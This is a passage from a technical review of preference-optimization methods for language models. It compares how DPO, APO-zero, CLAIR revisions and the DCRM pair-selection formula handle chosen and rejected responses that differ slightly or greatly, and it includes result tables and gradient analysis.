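Removing the step weights lowered scores by 0.43 and 0.25 points, and removing the ranked list lowered them by 2.44 and 1.20. Most of the advantage over DPO therefore comes from learning from more solutions. Plain DPO also improved both models, even though solutions from the same tree often share their early steps.

In another experiment, the group varied the quality of the rejected solutions, which ChatGPT had scored from −100 to 100. DPO worked best when the rejected solutions were of middling quality and less well when their scores averaged 86. The researchers conclude that DPO struggles to learn from small differences. But they measured quality, not shared text, and an "incorrect" solution that scored 86 may have little wrong with it.

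### Small differences in chat responses

The case for small differences comes mainly from chat data. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer while keeping most of it intact. The revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. They call this method CLAIR and compare it with three other ways of making pairs for the same prompts.

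They tested the models on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers from 16 benchmarks, including MATH and GSM8K. The table gives the share of distinct tokens that two responses have in common, their average edit distance in characters, and the best improvement among 18 checkpoints, in points:

| Chosen over rejected response | Tokens in common | Edit distance | DPO | APO-zero |
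|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better over worse of two samples from the model | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better over worse of two answers by other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| New answer by the stronger model over the original | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, where a stronger model writes the chosen response and Llama writes the rejected one. The revisions stay closer to Llama's response, and training on them gave results 5.6 points higher with DPO and 9.4 points higher with APO-zero. This is good evidence that unnecessary differences between the two responses do harm when a stronger model writes the chosen one.

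The CLAIR result is weaker evidence for plain DPO on nearly identical pairs. With DPO, pairs of the model's own samples beat the CLAIR pairs by 3.45 points, and the large CLAIR gain came only with APO-zero. On a second version of the test, with different questions, DPO training gained 5.05 points with the CLAIR pairs and 5.20 with the model's own samples. The revisions are also far from minimal compared with the pencil problem. At about four characters per token, 1,108 characters are about 280 tokens. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three but also rewrites most of the surrounding sentences.

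APO-zero is supposed to raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be β times each response's log-probability gain over the reference model. The loss is −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻), and the update follows

δ(r⁺)g⁺ − δ(r⁻)g⁻, where δ(r) = σ(r)(1 − σ(r))

At the start, both weights are 0.25, so the first update has the same direction as DPO's. If DPO would lower the chosen response's probability at that point, so would APO-zero. This agrees with what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw on held-out pairs, where the two losses behaved alike early on and DPO later made both responses less probable.

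APO-zero differs from DPO when the rejected response has lost more log-probability than the chosen one. If the chosen response is still at its reference probability and the rejected one has lost 30 nats, then with β = 0.1 APO-zero gives the chosen gradient 5.5 times the weight of the rejected one. For the suffix token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio above 4 was enough to stop the token from losing probability. But if both responses have lost 30 nats, the ratio is 1, and APO-zero, unlike DPO-Positive, has no extra term that pulls the chosen response back up.

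Huang and Goyal turn the preference for small differences into a formula, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability distance + 1)

The reward gap comes from a separate reward model. The probability distance is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Across the datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, slightly stronger than the correlations for edit distance (−0.51), probability distance (−0.55) or the reward gap (0.43) alone.

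They also used the formula to select pairs. For each prompt, they took the pair of Llama-3.2-1B responses with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the largest reward gap. The average edit distance fell from 434 to 356 tokens and the probability distance from 120 to 64 nats, while the reward gap shrank from 0.042 to 0.036. They report better chat results from this kind of selection in every setting, though none of their three benchmarks tests mathematics. Choosing closer pairs can therefore improve chat results even when the reward gap shrinks.

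The probability distance is the more interesting part for arithmetic because it can detect an incoherent suffix. In the correct pencil solution from the running example, 36 has probability 0.6 and each of the twelve suffix tokens has probability 0.9. In the corrupted solution, 38 has probability 0.3 and the same suffix tokens have probability 0.6 each. The probability distance is 5.6 nats and the denominator is 7.6. In the sampled pair, where the wrong solution continues consistently, the distance is only about 0.7 nats and the denominator is 5.7. If the reward gaps are equal, DCRM is higher for the sampled pair, although its edit distance is four times as large. If the suffix probabilities are instead 0.99 in the correct solution and 0.98 in the corrupted one, the corrupted pair's denominator drops to 2.8 and the ranking reverses.

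### Suffix, origin, error and loss

The harmful and helpful results come from pairs that differ in more than their edit distance. The table adds two datasets from earlier sections. Where it gives more than one change, the values come from different models, scores or losses:

| Pairs | Shared text after the first difference | Source of the chosen response | What the difference contains | Loss | Result |
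|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment replies with a suffix | Unbroken | Researchers' template | The whole error | DPO | Chosen log-probability fell |
| JSON records | Mostly unbroken | Correct records | Usually one wrong label | DPO | F1 −0.6 to +1.5 |
| Step-DPO | At most the rest of a step | Usually the model's own attempts | The first wrong step | DPO | MATH −0.8 to +3.0 |
| Pivotal tokens | None | Model's own samples | A better or worse choice | DPO | MATH +3.4 |
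| Full solutions in *Full-Step-DPO* | Scattered | Sampled solutions | The error and much else | DPO | MATH −33.9 to 0 |
| TPO's preference trees | Scattered | Existing data or Qwen2-7B-Instruct | The error and later steps | DPO | Average +2.4 and +5.7 |
| CLAIR | Scattered but extensive | GPT-4 Turbo | Errors and style | DPO, APO-zero | MixEval-Hard +0.55, +7.65 |
| DCRM's same-model pairs | Scattered | Model's own samples | General quality | DPO | AlpacaEval +8.7 and +9.8 |

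The probability of the chosen response fell for the sentiment replies, which have an unbroken suffix. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw it fall later in DPO training on all four of their datasets, including CLAIR, so the fall doesn't require an unbroken suffix. The mathematics methods that worked with plain DPO cut the suffix or used solutions that had continued independently. If the suffix argument is right, such pairs should be safer, but the outcomes in the table aren't comparable. A fall in log-probability doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, and the JSON scores barely changed despite long shared suffixes.

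The source of the chosen response matters separately. In Step-DPO, GPT-4's corrections helped less than steps written by the model being trained, and in the CLAIR experiment, new answers from a stronger model did the most damage. A corrupted pair avoids this problem if the model being trained wrote the chosen solution.

The effect on shared tokens also depends on which response was edited. In a corrupted pair, the rejected solution is the edited one, so the model probably assigns the shared suffix a higher probability in the chosen solution, and the derivation predicts that the shared tokens lose probability. CLAIR edits the chosen response and leaves the rejected one as the model wrote it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the originals started with high likelihood and the revisions with low likelihood. If this also holds for the tokens they share, those in the suffix should gain probability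 instead.

A repair also has to fix every later number that depends on the mistake, though. If an editor starts from the sampled pencil mistake and changes only the first 38 to 36, the "chosen" solution continues with "38 − 7 = 31" and is still wrong. A complete repair also changes the second 38 and both 31s, for an edit distance of 4. This reproduces the sampled pair, in which both solutions continue coherently.
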